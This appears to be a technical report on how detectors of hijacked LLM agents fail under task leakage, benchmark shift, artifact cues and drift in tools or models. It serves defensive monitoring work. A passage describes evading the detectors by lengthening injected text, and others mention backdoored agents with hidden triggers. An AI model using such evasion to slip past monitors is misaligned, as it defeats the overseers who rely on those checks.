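Testing a detector on randomly held-out sessions may not reveal overfitting if those sessions repeat tasks from the training set. In May 2026, *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, a study by Sultan Zavrak that later work calls MCPShield, measured how much this overlap can inflate supervised detectors' test scores. Its main data set, RAS-Eval, contains 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions from 80 tasks, such as managing files or searching the web.

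Zavrak split the sessions into training and test sets in two ways. In the random split, sessions of the same task could appear in both sets. In the second split, 70% of the tasks went to training, 10% to deciding when to stop training and 20% to the test, with no task in more than one group. One version of the detector used metadata: the tool's name, a number derived from the arguments and the length of the result. The other version used a numerical representation of the text in the arguments and results.

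| Features | AUROC, shared tasks | AUROC, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 |

The metadata detector wrongly ranks a harmless session above an attacked one in about 10% of pairs when the test tasks also appear in the training data, and in 36% when they don't. Zavrak attributes the difference to memorisation. Different tasks use different tools, so a detector can learn which combinations of tools came with attacks in the training data. That helps when the same task returns, but is little use for detecting attacks on a new task. The content detector's rankings worsen less on unseen tasks, since planted text and altered arguments have something in common across tasks.

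The size of the drop is uncertain because 20 per cent of 80 tasks is only 16, and the metadata result on unseen tasks had a standard deviation of 0.106 over three runs.

Zavrak measured this inflation in AUROC and gave no false-positive rate for the random split, so the study does not show how many false alerts memorisation would hide. It does give false-positive rates for content detectors on unseen tasks. The precision column below applies Bayes' rule to them:

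| Supervised detector | AUROC | Recall | FPR | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.975 | 92.7% | 7.1% | 21% |
| GraphSAGE | 0.917 | 76.9% | 10.7% | 13% |
| Logistic regression | 0.917 | 86.5% | 12.8% | 12% |
| Graph attention network | 0.891 | 83.2% | 17.8% | 9% |
| Random forest | 0.974 | 96.6% | 19.1% | 9% |

XGBoost and random forest combine many decision trees, while GraphSAGE and the graph attention network are neural networks that treat a session as a graph of linked calls. The two tree methods have almost the same AUROC, but at the standard threshold of 0.5 the random forest raises nearly three times as many false alerts as XGBoost. Even XGBoost would raise about four false alerts for each true one if 2% of sessions were attacked.

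Memorising tasks does not inflate every test score. When Abbasi and colleagues held out 35 tasks from AgentDrift, no detector's AUROC changed by more than chance could explain. A logistic regression that used only tool counts scored 0.777 on familiar tasks and 0.788 on new ones. All AgentDrift tasks in one field, such as banking, share the same set of tools, so the tool set does not identify the task. A random split is probably most misleading when each of an agent's tasks has its own tools.

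Many published tests don't show whether a detector has overfit its training logs. The standard test set in *TrajAD* takes 10% of the samples from each of 13 tasks and leaves the rest for training, so every test task also appears in training. Abbasi and colleagues found that *TrajAD* also includes a stricter test that holds out a whole field. Of the eleven evaluations they audited, three included no change between training and test data, and the other eight included it only in a limited form.

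The shop can apply the same idea to its own log by testing the monitor on data that differs from the training data in the ways future work will. It can hold out whole types of request to see how the monitor handles new ones, and the latest month to see how it handles changes over time. The false-positive rate will probably be higher than with a random split, and closer to what the analysts will see.

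### From one benchmark to another

A stricter test is to train a detector on one benchmark and run it on another. Abbasi and colleagues trained five supervised detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo's recorded office tasks. As a control, they also trained the same types of detector on AgentDojo itself, always testing on tasks left out of the training. These are the AUROCs on AgentDojo:

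| Supervised detector | Trained on AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, behaviour only | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Logistic regression, behaviour and tool counts | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| GRU, order of calls and behaviour | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step embeddings | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Text classifier | 0.520 | 0.996 |

No detector trained on AgentDrift did measurably better than chance on AgentDojo. A low score could mean that a detector's features carry no information about attacks on AgentDojo, so the control trains each detector on AgentDojo itself. The last three detectors' features clearly do carry that information. The behaviour-only regression is weaker even when trained on AgentDojo, so its poor transfer is less clear evidence of overfitting.

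At its training threshold, the regression with tool counts flagged 22.4% of harmless AgentDojo traces and 22.5% of hijacked ones. A detector that flags both groups equally often does no better than picking sessions at random, so its precision equals the prevalence of hijacking. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, analysts would get about 49 false alerts for each true one.

The text classifier flagged nothing on AgentDojo, so its false-positive rate and recall were both zero. Overfitting can therefore make a detector miss attacks as well as raise false alerts, depending on where the new scores fall relative to the old threshold. Anyone who counts only false alerts would mistake the missed attacks for success. The shop could test for this by staging a few hijacks in a test copy of its system and checking whether the monitor flags them.

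The two benchmarks differ in their tools, the origin of their traces, how their attacks were constructed and how they define a hijack. Abbasi and colleagues cannot say which difference caused the failure. The AlignmentCheck judge monitor, which they did not train on either benchmark, ranked AgentDojo traces well, so the task was possible. But the judge's threshold did not transfer. With Llama as the judge, choosing the threshold on AgentDojo instead of AgentDrift lowered the false-positive rate by 6.4 percentage points and recall by 7.5 points.

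Liu found a similar failure in the supervised classifiers that screen tool results. At thresholds that flag 1% of harmless texts, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark of attacks hidden in emails, tables and code answers, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Liu set each threshold on the same harmless texts used for the test, so a badly placed threshold cannot explain the difference.

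PIGuard's published training data includes 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, with the surrounding emails and tables. Liu's BIPIA test used only attacks missing from that data, but they came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of document. The training data also includes 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in results from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the results containing attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those containing other attacks, so training on an attack's wording did not help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar.

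### Cues left by the way the data were made

Abbasi and colleagues examined what their text classifier had learned from AgentDrift. The word it associated most strongly with "harmless" was "2026", which occurs in 74% of ordinary harmless training traces and 85% of failed attacks, but in only 5% of successful attacks. The language model that wrote the traces followed a different template for each category, and some templates produced dates more often, so the difference is not an effect of hijacking.

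Neither deleting the digits nor disguising the names changed the classifier's AUROC on AgentDrift by more than 0.001, because the templates also differ in many other words. Similarly, if an organisation trains its monitor on synthetic attacks generated with one prompt and harmless sessions from its real log, the detector may learn to recognise generated text rather than attacks.

In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases from the attack templates occur in 99.6% of hijacked traces and in no trace from an attack-free run. A rule that searches for those phrases achieves an AUROC of 0.998 without examining what the agent did. The phrases also occur in 94.7% of the traces in which the attack failed, so a detector that relies on them tends to flag agents that ignored the planted text.

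In Zavrak's data, the harmless sessions came from eight language models and the attacked ones all came from a single model, glm-4-flash, so a detector that reads content could partly be recognising that model's style. Zavrak checked that metadata did not reveal which model had produced a harmless session, but could not rule out that content did.

A cue can also be a number, such as the average length of the tool results. This feature had the most weight in the behaviour-only regression that Abbasi and colleagues trained on AgentDrift, and short results pushed the score towards "attack". But on AgentDojo, hijacked traces have slightly longer results than harmless ones. The shop's tools return short results such as "refund allowed" and "sent", so this regression could give a high score to an ordinary refund.

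An attacker can exploit the same length cue, because planted text is part of a tool result. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the planted text in AgentDrift, the recall of the regression with tool counts fell from 77% to 3%, and the GRU caught nothing. They did not test whether an agent would still obey the longer text. Removing the length features prevents this evasion, but it also lowered the behaviour-only regression's AUROC by 0.11 to 0.22 in tests on fields missing from its training data.

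## Changes in tools, tasks and data after deployment

A threshold set on fresh harmless sessions keeps its false-positive rate only while new sessions resemble those. After deployment, even if the agent's model stays the same, the shop may rename a tool, change its refund rules or start selling to restaurants. A change that alters what normal traces look like counts as drift, and a monitor that still uses the old baseline may then flag harmless work.

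This problem predates AI agents. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Anomaly Detection Under Normality Distribution Shift in Dynamic Graphs*, give the example of a network whose links change over time. When a harmless new link differs from the pattern the detector learned in training, the detector classifies it as an anomaly. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, add that changes in normal behaviour harm one-class detectors more than other detectors. These detectors learn nothing about attacks, so changes in attacks do not make them outdated.

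### Small changes with large effects

*Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) describes Praetor, a one-class monitor that sits between an agent and its tools. For each call, Praetor compares the tool and the three tools before it with the combinations in its log of harmless traces, and it blocks a call that does not fit. Suppose the shop's developers rename `get_order` to `fetch_order`. In the kettle session, call 3 would then use an unfamiliar tool name, and calls 4, 5 and 6 would each have that name among their three preceding tools. Four of the six calls would no longer match the log, although the agent did the same work. Praetor would stop the session at call 3, before the refund.

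A change of units can be worse. If `issue_refund` starts to take amounts in cents, the log records the kettle refund as 3,800, which is 188 standard deviations above the shop's mean. A monitor that previously raised alerts at €110 would now flag every refund above €1.10.

Prices change more slowly but can also cause false alerts. Praetor records the range of each numeric argument and widens it by 5% at both ends. If the café owner's €190 was the largest refund in the log, the upper limit is €199.50. After a 10% price rise, the same smashed delivery costs €209, and Praetor blocks the refund. New users can cause false alerts too. When the shop opens in Germany, `send_email` may use a new template called `refund_de`, which Praetor rejects because it accepts only values from the log for arguments of this type.

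The results that tools return also change. If `get_order` starts returning a delivery map, a monitor that checks for unexpected fields or measures the length of results will react. Results can change even when the tool does not. Zhang and colleagues list refreshed search indexes and altered configurations among the sources of drift in applications built on language models. At the shop, `search_help` would return different text as soon as staff rewrote the help pages.

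The monitor's own components can also change. Praetor uses a small language model to turn text arguments into numerical representations, which it then compares. Updating that model invalidates the stored representations, and Dang says the operator must then rebuild the profile.

### Outages and retries

Suppose the order database stops responding and the agent calls `get_order` ten times before it gets an answer. The kettle session now has 15 calls instead of 6, which is 4.5 standard deviations above the shop's mean and over the threshold. Other sessions that need the database during the outage may go over the threshold for the same reason and give the analysts a batch of alerts with a single cause.

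Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, tested fixed rules that limit what an agent or script may do with its tools. They replayed traces with injected faults and misuse in 225 runs across five rule sets. Retry amplification, a measure of how far retries multiply calls, was 3.774 under the loosest set and 1.378 under the strictest. If we read these figures as attempts per necessary call, a six-call session grows to about 23 calls under the loosest rules, which is 8.3 standard deviations above the shop's mean, and to about 8 calls under the strictest, which is well below the threshold.

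But task success fell from 35.6% to 6.7% between the same two sets. The strict set also prevented more violations, so the retry limits may not be the only cause of the drop.

The shop could instead count repeated failed calls to one tool as a single call when it measures session length. It would then need a separate count of failures, or the monitor could overlook an agent stuck in a loop. A one-class detector can also learn what retries look like if the baseline includes an outage. For example, Praetor accepts repeated calls to a search tool when they occur in its training traces.

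### A new mix of work and a new rule

Drift has two forms that need different remedies. Let x be a trace and y its status, harmless or harmful. The probability of seeing both together is

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

Engineers often use "data drift" to mean a change in P(x), how often each kind of trace occurs, and "concept drift" to mean a change in P(y | x), whether a given trace is acceptable. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* warns that teams that confuse the two apply the wrong remedy.

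For a change in the mix, suppose the monitor flags 4.5% of the shop's ordinary harmless sessions and 55% of harmless sessions about large deliveries. At first, large deliveries make up 1% of harmless sessions, and the overall FPR is 5%. Then the shop signs contracts with restaurants, and the share rises to 10%:

0.90 × 0.045 + 0.10 × 0.55 = 9.6%

The monitor treats each kind of session as before, but false alerts almost double. At 2% prevalence and 80% recall, precision falls from 25% to 15%.

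A change in what is acceptable can cause false alerts. Suppose the agent must call `check_policy` before every refund until the end of June, but from July the shop lets it refund anything under €20 without a check. A €12 refund without a check was a breach in June and is correct in July, but the two traces are identical, so the monitor keeps flagging such refunds and the alerts are now false. If a rule becomes stricter, the monitor may instead miss breaches. For example, if the shop stops letting the agent change delivery addresses, the baseline still contains old sessions full of address changes, so the monitor may treat new ones as normal.

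When only the mix changes, the old sessions are still valid examples, and the shop can add recent ones or recalibrate. When the rule changes, some old sessions are labeled incorrectly under the new rule. The shop has to remove or relabel them, because adding new data about restaurants won't correct those labels.

A change in the mix of sessions alone can reduce the performance of a detector that handles some kinds of session worse than others. The shop's monitor is one such detector, as are the supervised detectors that Abbasi and colleagues found to flag hard negatives far more often than ordinary traces. Han and colleagues write that a change in the mix alone does not reduce a model's performance, which is true if the model handles every kind of session equally well.

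### How familiar are the tools?

For new tools, drift is easy to measure. Tool coverage is the share of new tool calls whose tool appeared in the training logs:

tool coverage = calls to known tools / all new tool calls

Abbasi and colleagues count a tool as known only if it occurs in a harmless training trace.

Coverage counts calls, so it can stay high even when a change affects most sessions. At the shop, `find_customer` is the first call in almost every session. If the developers rename it, a six-call session still has a coverage of 83%, but almost every session contains an unknown tool. A one-class detector that flags any unknown tool would have an FPR close to 100%. Renaming `export_orders`, which the agent uses about once a month, would barely affect coverage or the FPR.

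To isolate the effect of unfamiliar tools, Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of randomly chosen tools in the AgentDrift test traces. The number of calls, their arguments and the length of the results stayed the same, and so did the thresholds. These are the results for three supervised detectors with all tool names visible and with none:

| Supervised detector | AUROC, coverage 100% | AUROC, coverage 0% | FPR, coverage 100% | FPR, coverage 0% |
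|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0.284 | 0.284 |
| Logistic regression, behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 0.192 | 0.657 |
| GRU, order of calls and behaviour | 0.936 | 0.674 | 0.045 | 0.737 |

In a deployment where 2% of sessions are hijacked, the GRU would go from 44 false alerts per 1,000 sessions to 722, and the regression with tool counts from 188 to 644. At those higher rates, no more than about 3% of their alerts would be real, even if they caught every hijack.

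The best detector on familiar tools becomes the worst on unfamiliar ones well before coverage reaches zero. At 77.5% coverage, the regression with tool counts has an AUROC of 0.853, ahead of the behaviour-only regression. At 48.3%, its AUROC is 0.825, statistically indistinguishable from that of the behaviour-only regression. The GRU loses its lead over the regression with tool counts between these two coverage levels. A company that chose its monitor by testing candidates on familiar tools could therefore regret the choice after replacing about half of those tools.

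The regression's AUROC falls by less than 0.1, but its false positive rate more than triples. Most of the new false alerts occur because scores rose together past an unchanged threshold.

### Why an unknown tool raises the score

Before the regression adds up its weighted features, it standardises each tool count by subtracting the training mean and dividing by the standard deviation. A tool with a count of zero therefore still contributes to the score.

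Suppose the shop's detector has learned that `check_policy` usually appears in harmless sessions. Its average count is 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and its weight is −0.8. A session without it contributes

−0.8 × (0 − 0.6) / 0.5 = +0.96

so the absence of a reassuring tool counts as evidence of an attack. If someone renames the tool, the detector adds the same 0.96 even though the agent did check the policy. When the detector recognises no tool at all, every tool count is zero, and the whole group of tool features adds one constant to the score of every session.

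Abbasi and colleagues measured this constant by training on four of AgentDrift's five fields and testing on the fifth, which shares no tools with the others. The constant added between 1.65 and 1.90 to the log-odds of an attack, multiplying the estimated odds by 5 to 7 regardless of what the agent did. Only 11% to 15% of training traces had a tool contribution that high.

The GRU uses one shared code for all unknown tools, but none appear in its training traces, so it never learns what that code should mean. Its tool inputs raised the scores of harmless traces from the missing field by an average of 6.5 log-odds units relative to harmless training traces, compared with 0.5 for ordinary test traces.

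The constant may not favour an alert. The score falls when a tool that the detector associates with attacks is absent, and in another company's log such tools might outweigh those it associates with harmless activity. New tools would then cause missed attacks instead of false alerts.

### Hiding tool names during training

The remedy is to train the detector on traces that include unknown tools. Abbasi and colleagues trained another GRU on traces in which each tool name had a 20% chance of being replaced by the code for an unknown tool. Its false positive rate stayed between 0.053 and 0.070 as they removed tool names from the test traces.

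The method did not reduce performance on familiar tools, where the new GRU had an AUROC of 0.943, compared with 0.936 for the original. At zero coverage, its AUROC was 0.794, up from 0.674 but still below the behaviour-only regression's 0.830. For the regression with tool counts, the researchers added a second copy of the training set with all tool counts set to zero. When those counts were missing, the retrained regression ranked traces almost exactly as the behaviour-only regression did.

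This training prevents the detector from treating every unknown tool as suspicious, but it does not enable the detector to identify which new tools are dangerous. A detector that receives only tool names cannot determine that `courier_status` looks up a parcel while `wire_funds` moves money.

A tool that has only been renamed is easier to handle than a new one, because the stored log already records its use. The developers can replace the old name with the new one throughout the log, or give each tool an identifier that doesn't change when the tool is renamed.

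### When the whole field is new

Masking names changes only the tools, while a new field of work also changes the requests, results and session lengths. One test left each AgentDrift field out of the training data in turn. The regression with tool counts flagged 50% to 72% of harmless traces from the missing field, compared with 12% to 32% when the training data included that field. The behaviour-only regression's threshold carried over in four of the five fields.

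The GRU raised too many alerts in three fields, where its false positive rates rose from at most 7% to between 44% and 76%. Whether the old threshold produced too many alerts or too few varied among three copies trained from different random starting points. A company could therefore find few false alerts when testing one copy, then many after retraining on the same log.

Unknown inputs do not explain all of these failures. The supervised detector based on step embeddings represents calls by their meaning, so it can process a new tool name like any other text. It still ranked traces from fields left out of training well, with AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.959. Yet its FPR rose from 0.1% on familiar fields to between 4.6% and 10.6% in the medical, coding and web fields. In banking and email, recall fell instead, to 34.5% and 62.0%. The detector's scores shifted in different directions in different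 fields, even though every input was the same type of data as in training.

An organisation could keep such a detector and change only its threshold. Abbasi and colleagues took 200 unlabelled traces from the missing field and chose a threshold that reproduced the alert rate on familiar work. This reduced the average false positive rate of the regression with tool counts to between 22% and 31%, roughly half its previous level. But when they tested the method at 2% prevalence, the GRU caught only 12% to 27% of hijacks.

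Resetting the threshold changes how many sessions the monitor flags but not how it ranks them. If the monitor now ranks attacks poorly, raising the threshold to shorten the review queue also removes attacks from it. Conformal calibration on labelled harmless sessions has the same limitation because it only sets the threshold.

AgentDrift exaggerates the change a typical company would face, because its fields share no tools. When Abbasi and colleagues ran a similar test on recorded AgentDojo runs, the regression with tool counts did not consistently do worse than the behaviour-only one. The size of the rise in false alerts is therefore specific to AgentDrift, but the cause is easy to check for in any detector that counts tools.

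### Tests for drift

Before changing the monitor, an organisation can test whether the agent's work has changed. The simplest test compares how often the agent uses each tool. Suppose that in the shop's baseline 60% of calls look something up, 25% check policies or issue refunds, 14% send messages and 1% do anything else. Of this week's 1,000 calls, 520, 330, 140 and 10 fall into these groups. A chi-square test squares each difference from the expected count and divides it by that count:

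(520 − 600)² / 600 + (330 − 250)² / 250 = 36.3

The last two groups add nothing to the total. The work has probably changed, because the total would exceed 7.8 in only 5% of weeks if calls were independent and the mix had not changed. But calls are not independent, since a refund session includes both a policy check and a refund, so the test will indicate drift in more than 5% of weeks even when the mix has not changed.

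The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence also compares two sets of shares. It multiplies each new share by the logarithm of the ratio of new share to old share, and adds the results. It is zero when the shares are equal, and here it is 0.017. A new tool has an old share of zero, which makes the divergence infinite. The chi-square test fails for the same reason, so both need to be used alongside tool coverage.

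Tool shares also reveal nothing about the refunds in cents, because the agent calls the same tools as before. Han and colleagues therefore compare the detector's scores:

1. Score a set of old harmless sessions and a set of new sessions.
2. Replace each score with its rank among the old sessions, as a share between 0 and 1. Raw scores often bunch together, for example between 0.9 and 1.0, which hides differences.
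3. Sort each set into the bins of a histogram and calculate the KL divergence between the two.
4. Mix the sessions, divide them at random into two sets of the original sizes, and calculate the divergence again. Repeat this many times.
5. Conclude that the scores have shifted if few of the random divisions produce a divergence as large as the real one.

This is a permutation test. If 12 of 999 random divisions match or exceed the real divergence, the probability of a divergence at least this large arising by chance is (12 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 1.3%. Shuffling whole sessions keeps each session's calls together.

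| Test | What it compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square on tool counts | Observed and expected calls to each tool | Treats calls in one session as independent |
| KL divergence of tool shares | The size of the difference in shares | Needs a cut-off and fails for new tools |
| t-test on one feature | Two averages | Misses changes that leave the average the same |
| Permutation test on scores | Two whole distributions of scores | Needs a set of old harmless sessions and repeated calculation |

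If half the shop's sessions shrink to three calls and the other half grow to nine, the average is still six. A t-test on the average number of calls would not detect the change, but the monitor could raise more false alerts about long sessions. Han and colleagues prefer the permutation test because it makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution and works better than the chi-square test on small samples.

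A positive drift test does not mean that false alerts have increased. With 100,000 independent calls, the chi-square test could detect a shift of just 0.4 percentage points from look-ups to refunds, which is too small for any analyst to notice. A shop that tests daily at the 5% level would also get about 18 false drift detections a year even if nothing changed.

None of these tests can distinguish a new mix of activity from a new rule. If the shop bans address changes and the agent keeps making them, the tool counts and scores do not change. The tests also cannot distinguish harmless drift from a wave of attacks. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the new sessions may include anomalies and leave it to people to remove them.

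### Baselines that follow the agent

According to AWS, a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous. AWS recommends recalculating the baseline over a rolling window, weekly for agents under active development and monthly or longer for stable ones. It gives no measurements to support these intervals.

An exponential moving average updates the baseline without storing a window of old sessions. Each day, the monitor calculates

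new baseline = (1 − w) × old baseline + w × today's average

where w is the weight of the latest day. If normal behaviour shifts suddenly and then stays put, the part of the shift still missing from the baseline after t days is (1 − w)^t. With a weight of 0.1, this is 0.9^t, which falls to one half after 6.6 days, so the baseline absorbs half of the shift in about seven days. Absorbing 90% takes 22 days.

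Suppose the shop introduces identity checks that lengthen the average session from 6 calls to 12, with a standard deviation that stays at 2. The monitor flags sessions 4 standard deviations above the baseline, which at first means 14 calls. If the new sessions follow a bell curve, 16% of harmless ones exceed that. At 1,000 sessions a day, the choice of weight has these effects:

| Weight per day | Half the shift absorbed after | Total false alerts from the shift | Days in an equally steady simple average |
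|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 34 days | about 1,800 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 7 days | about 400 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 1 day | about 170 | 3 |

About 160 of these alerts arrive on the first day, before the baseline is updated, and without updates the same number would arrive every day. With an update weight of 0.1, the daily false positive rate falls from 16% to 0.5% within a week, although the baseline has absorbed only half the shift by then. The rate falls this quickly because the alerts come from the longest sessions, and a small rise in the threshold prevents many of them.

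Fast updating shortens an alert flood, but it may also accept a harmful change as normal before anyone has examined it.

A weight of 0.5 also makes the baseline as unsteady as a simple average of three days, as the last column shows. On a Monday, about three quarters of that baseline would come from weekends, so ordinary weekday work could look unusual. Rare jobs fade from the baseline even with a weight of 0.1. A day from a month ago then counts only 4% as much as yesterday, so the monthly export may look new each time.

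Updating the standard deviation along with the mean makes the monitor temporarily less sensitive. Halfway through the change, the baseline is an equal mixture of six-call and twelve-call sessions. Its mean is 9, but the gap between the two groups raises its standard deviation to 3.6. The threshold is then 23 calls, compared with 14 before the change and 20 after it.

The shop must also decide whether to include flagged sessions in the baseline. If it excludes them, the monitor may never adapt. After the change to cents, the monitor would flag almost every refund, exclude it and compare the next one with the same outdated baseline. Including every flagged session would add attacks to the baseline as well.

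Dang leaves the decision to people. When an operator approves a call that Praetor blocked, the call joins a queue, and a scheduled job, run every night for example, adds the approved behaviour to the profile, rebuilding only the affected parts. The agent cannot do the new work until someone approves it, so a busy release day could leave many calls waiting for approval.

With its normal set of tools, Praetor caused 2.0% of harmless tasks to fail. Dang also tested it after replacing 20% of the tools, but Abbasi and colleagues note that this test used only harmless traffic. Such a test can measure false alerts but not whether the monitor still stops attacks after the change.

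Han and colleagues' system, OWAD, tries to reduce the reviewing. It looks for a small set of new sessions that, combined with the old sessions that still fit, reproduces the new distribution of scores. People label only this set. When OWAD updates the detector, it limits how much it changes the parts that matter for old behaviour that is still normal, which should help with problems such as the forgotten monthly export. Han and colleagues report that OWAD adapted better than earlier methods and needed fewer labels. They tested it with detectors that were one-class neural networks. Their data included ten years of network traffic, 214 days of supercomputer logs and 58 days of login records, all from computer systems without AI agents.

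A monitor that is updated regularly still needs to be tested after each update. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) studied three supervised detectors of malicious Android apps, using 129,000 apps collected over more than three years. Other researchers had reported F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of up to 0.99. Pendlebury and colleagues argued that such results were often inflated, partly because training sets contained apps from after the test period, which a deployed detector would not have had. An extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that classifiers may perform inconsistently over time even with retraining.

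The shop can apply this design to its own log. For each update rule it is considering, it can build the baseline from January to March and measure the FPR in April, then add April and measure May. This shows how many false alerts a weekly, monthly or moving-average baseline would have raised as the shop's tools and prices changed. To count them, the shop has to establish which of the flagged sessions were harmless.

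## Changes to the agent's model and instructions

A monitor can start raising false alerts when the language model inside the agent changes, even if the shop's tools, prices and customers stay the same. The model chooses which tools to call, in what order and how often. Its instructions also affect those choices. They include the system prompt, which is text the developers put before every conversation, and the descriptions of what each tool does.

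### One task, two versions of the agent

Suppose the shop switches to a newer model and another customer reports a broken kettle:

| Turn | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `find_customer` | `find_customer` |
| 2 | `list_orders` | `list_orders` |
| 3 | `get_order` | `get_order` and `track_parcel` together |
| 4 | `check_policy` | `check_policy` and `search_help` together |
| 5 | `issue_refund` | `issue_refund` |
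| 6 | `send_email` | `get_order`, to confirm the refund |
| 7 | | `send_email` |

The customer gets the same refund and email, but the trace has nine calls instead of six. One consecutive pair, `issue_refund` followed by `get_order`, may also be new to the log. If the log sorts calls by when they finish, `track_parcel` may come before `get_order` in one session and after it in the next, even though the agent requested both at once.

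Suppose the shop's monitor checks only the number of calls in a session and raises an alert at 12. Sessions average 6 calls, with a standard deviation of 2. If session lengths follow a normal distribution, about 14 in 10,000 harmless sessions reach the threshold. If an update raises the average to 9, the threshold is only 1.5 standard deviations above the average instead of 3, and about 670 in 10,000 harmless sessions trigger false alerts, even though the agent does no more harm than before.

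An update can also shorten sessions. The last column below assumes that a hijack adds eight calls:

| Average calls | False alerts in 10,000 harmless sessions | Hijacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 31% |
| 6 | 14 | 84% |
| 9 | 670 | 99% |

If 2% of sessions are hijacked, raising the average length of harmless sessions from 6 to 9 calls lowers precision from 93% to 23%, even though the monitor catches more hijacks. The AUROC is 0.998 in all three rows because hijacked sessions always average eight more calls than harmless ones, so a test that measures only AUROC would miss the drop in precision.

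### How much tool use differs between models

A 50% increase, from 6 calls to 9, is plausible. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) compares 20 models on 7,040 tasks, in which agents can look up records of earlier work as well as act on their current environment. Four of the models, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, make between 13.07 and 13.81 calls to the environment per task. GPT-5.4 looks up old records only 0.14 times per task, while GPT-5.5 looks them up 6.41 times. Switching from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 on these tasks would therefore mean roughly 40% to 50% more calls per session, not counting calls that read or edit the agent's memory and skills. The shop's agent has no archive of earlier work to search, so its increase could be quite different.

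The model also affects how an agent reacts when its environment changes. Across all the models, agents averaged 10.72 rounds of tool use per task before a change and 12.70 on the first task the change affected. GPT-5.4 did not show this increase. A change of tools that caused no false alerts under one model could therefore cause some under its replacement.

Models also differ in how many tool calls they send at once. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) gave six models 423 problems in which an agent searches a mathematics library and submits code. GPT-5.4 sent three searches together in 77% of its search turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent two together in 82% and never sent more, Gemini 3 Flash sent several in 8%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite always made one call at a time. No model submitted more than one piece of code per turn.

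*E-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step product tasks, likewise found large differences in parallel calling, which can considerably reduce the number of turns in a run. Parallel calling does not necessarily reduce the number of calls, but it shortens the average gap between them. A monitor that measures turns or timing may therefore react to a new model even when the agent makes the same calls.

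The wording of an agent's instructions can affect its tool calls as much as the choice of model. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), Qwen2.5-72B called its tool in at most 3% of episodes under one wording of the instructions and in at least 61% under the others. Moving the tool's description into the system prompt changed call rates by up to a half. The newer Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters were also sensitive to the wording, while those with 14 billion or more called the tool under almost every wording. If an edit to the shop's prompt reduced calls to `check_policy` this much, a monitor that expects a policy check before each refund would flag most refunds.

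Sampling settings are easier to overlook. The temperature controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words, and therefore its choice of tools. A higher temperature might widen the spread of calls per session without changing the average, which is enough to cause false alerts. If the standard deviation rises from 2 to 3 around an average of 6 calls, about 230 of 10,000 harmless sessions reach the threshold of 12.

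### Announced updates, silent updates and chance

When an organisation replaces a model itself, it knows the date and can prepare. But a provider can also change a hosted model without changing the address to which the agent sends requests or the model name in the log. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes two cases. In the older one, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the share of GPT-4's generated code that ran as written fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. This result concerns code, not tool calls, and a change in formatting alone can stop code from running.

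Anthropic described three faults that affected Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025. Routing errors affected up to 16% of requests, and another fault put stray characters into the model's output. During such a fault, sessions with the same version label can behave differently. Stray characters could also end up in tool arguments, where a monitor that checks text might flag them.

Ordinary variation between runs makes unannounced changes hard to recognise. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compared repeated runs of identical tasks. About 60% of the differences began in the first two steps. Vague task descriptions reduced the consistency of arguments by 28%, a larger effect than the choice of model had. Even when two runs used the same tools in the same order, their written answers matched exactly less than 5% of the time, so a difference in wording is very weak evidence of an update.

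In a small manual trial, Chishti and colleagues gave 25 prompts to seven Claude models, three to five times each. A database function that Sonnet 4 wrote passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suggest the provider had silently changed something. But they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so chance could explain a single failure.

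At the shop, 6.7% of sessions reach nine calls even under the old model, so one nine-call session doesn't show that the new model makes more calls. The average of 25 sessions has a standard error of 2/√25, or 0.4 calls, so an average of nine would be 7.5 standard errors above the old model's average of six. Chance is very unlikely to explain that difference, but a change in the tasks could, for example after a delivery van accident damaged a day's parcels. To isolate the model's effect, the shop has to compare both models on the same tasks.

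### Whether a detector carries over to another model

*Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) tested supervised detectors of backdoored agents, which behave harmfully when an input contains a hidden trigger. Sanna collected about 200 traces from each of six models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. Half the traces were harmless and half had a simulated backdoor. For each model, Sanna trained a random forest on 51 features of its traces. The detectors correctly classified 92.7% of traces from the model whose traces they were trained on, but only 49.2% of traces from the other models.

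That accuracy is no better than chance, but it does not show how many false alerts the detectors raised. In a test set that is half harmless, a detector that flags everything and one that flags nothing both have an accuracy of 50%, but the first has an FPR of 100% and the second an FPR of zero.

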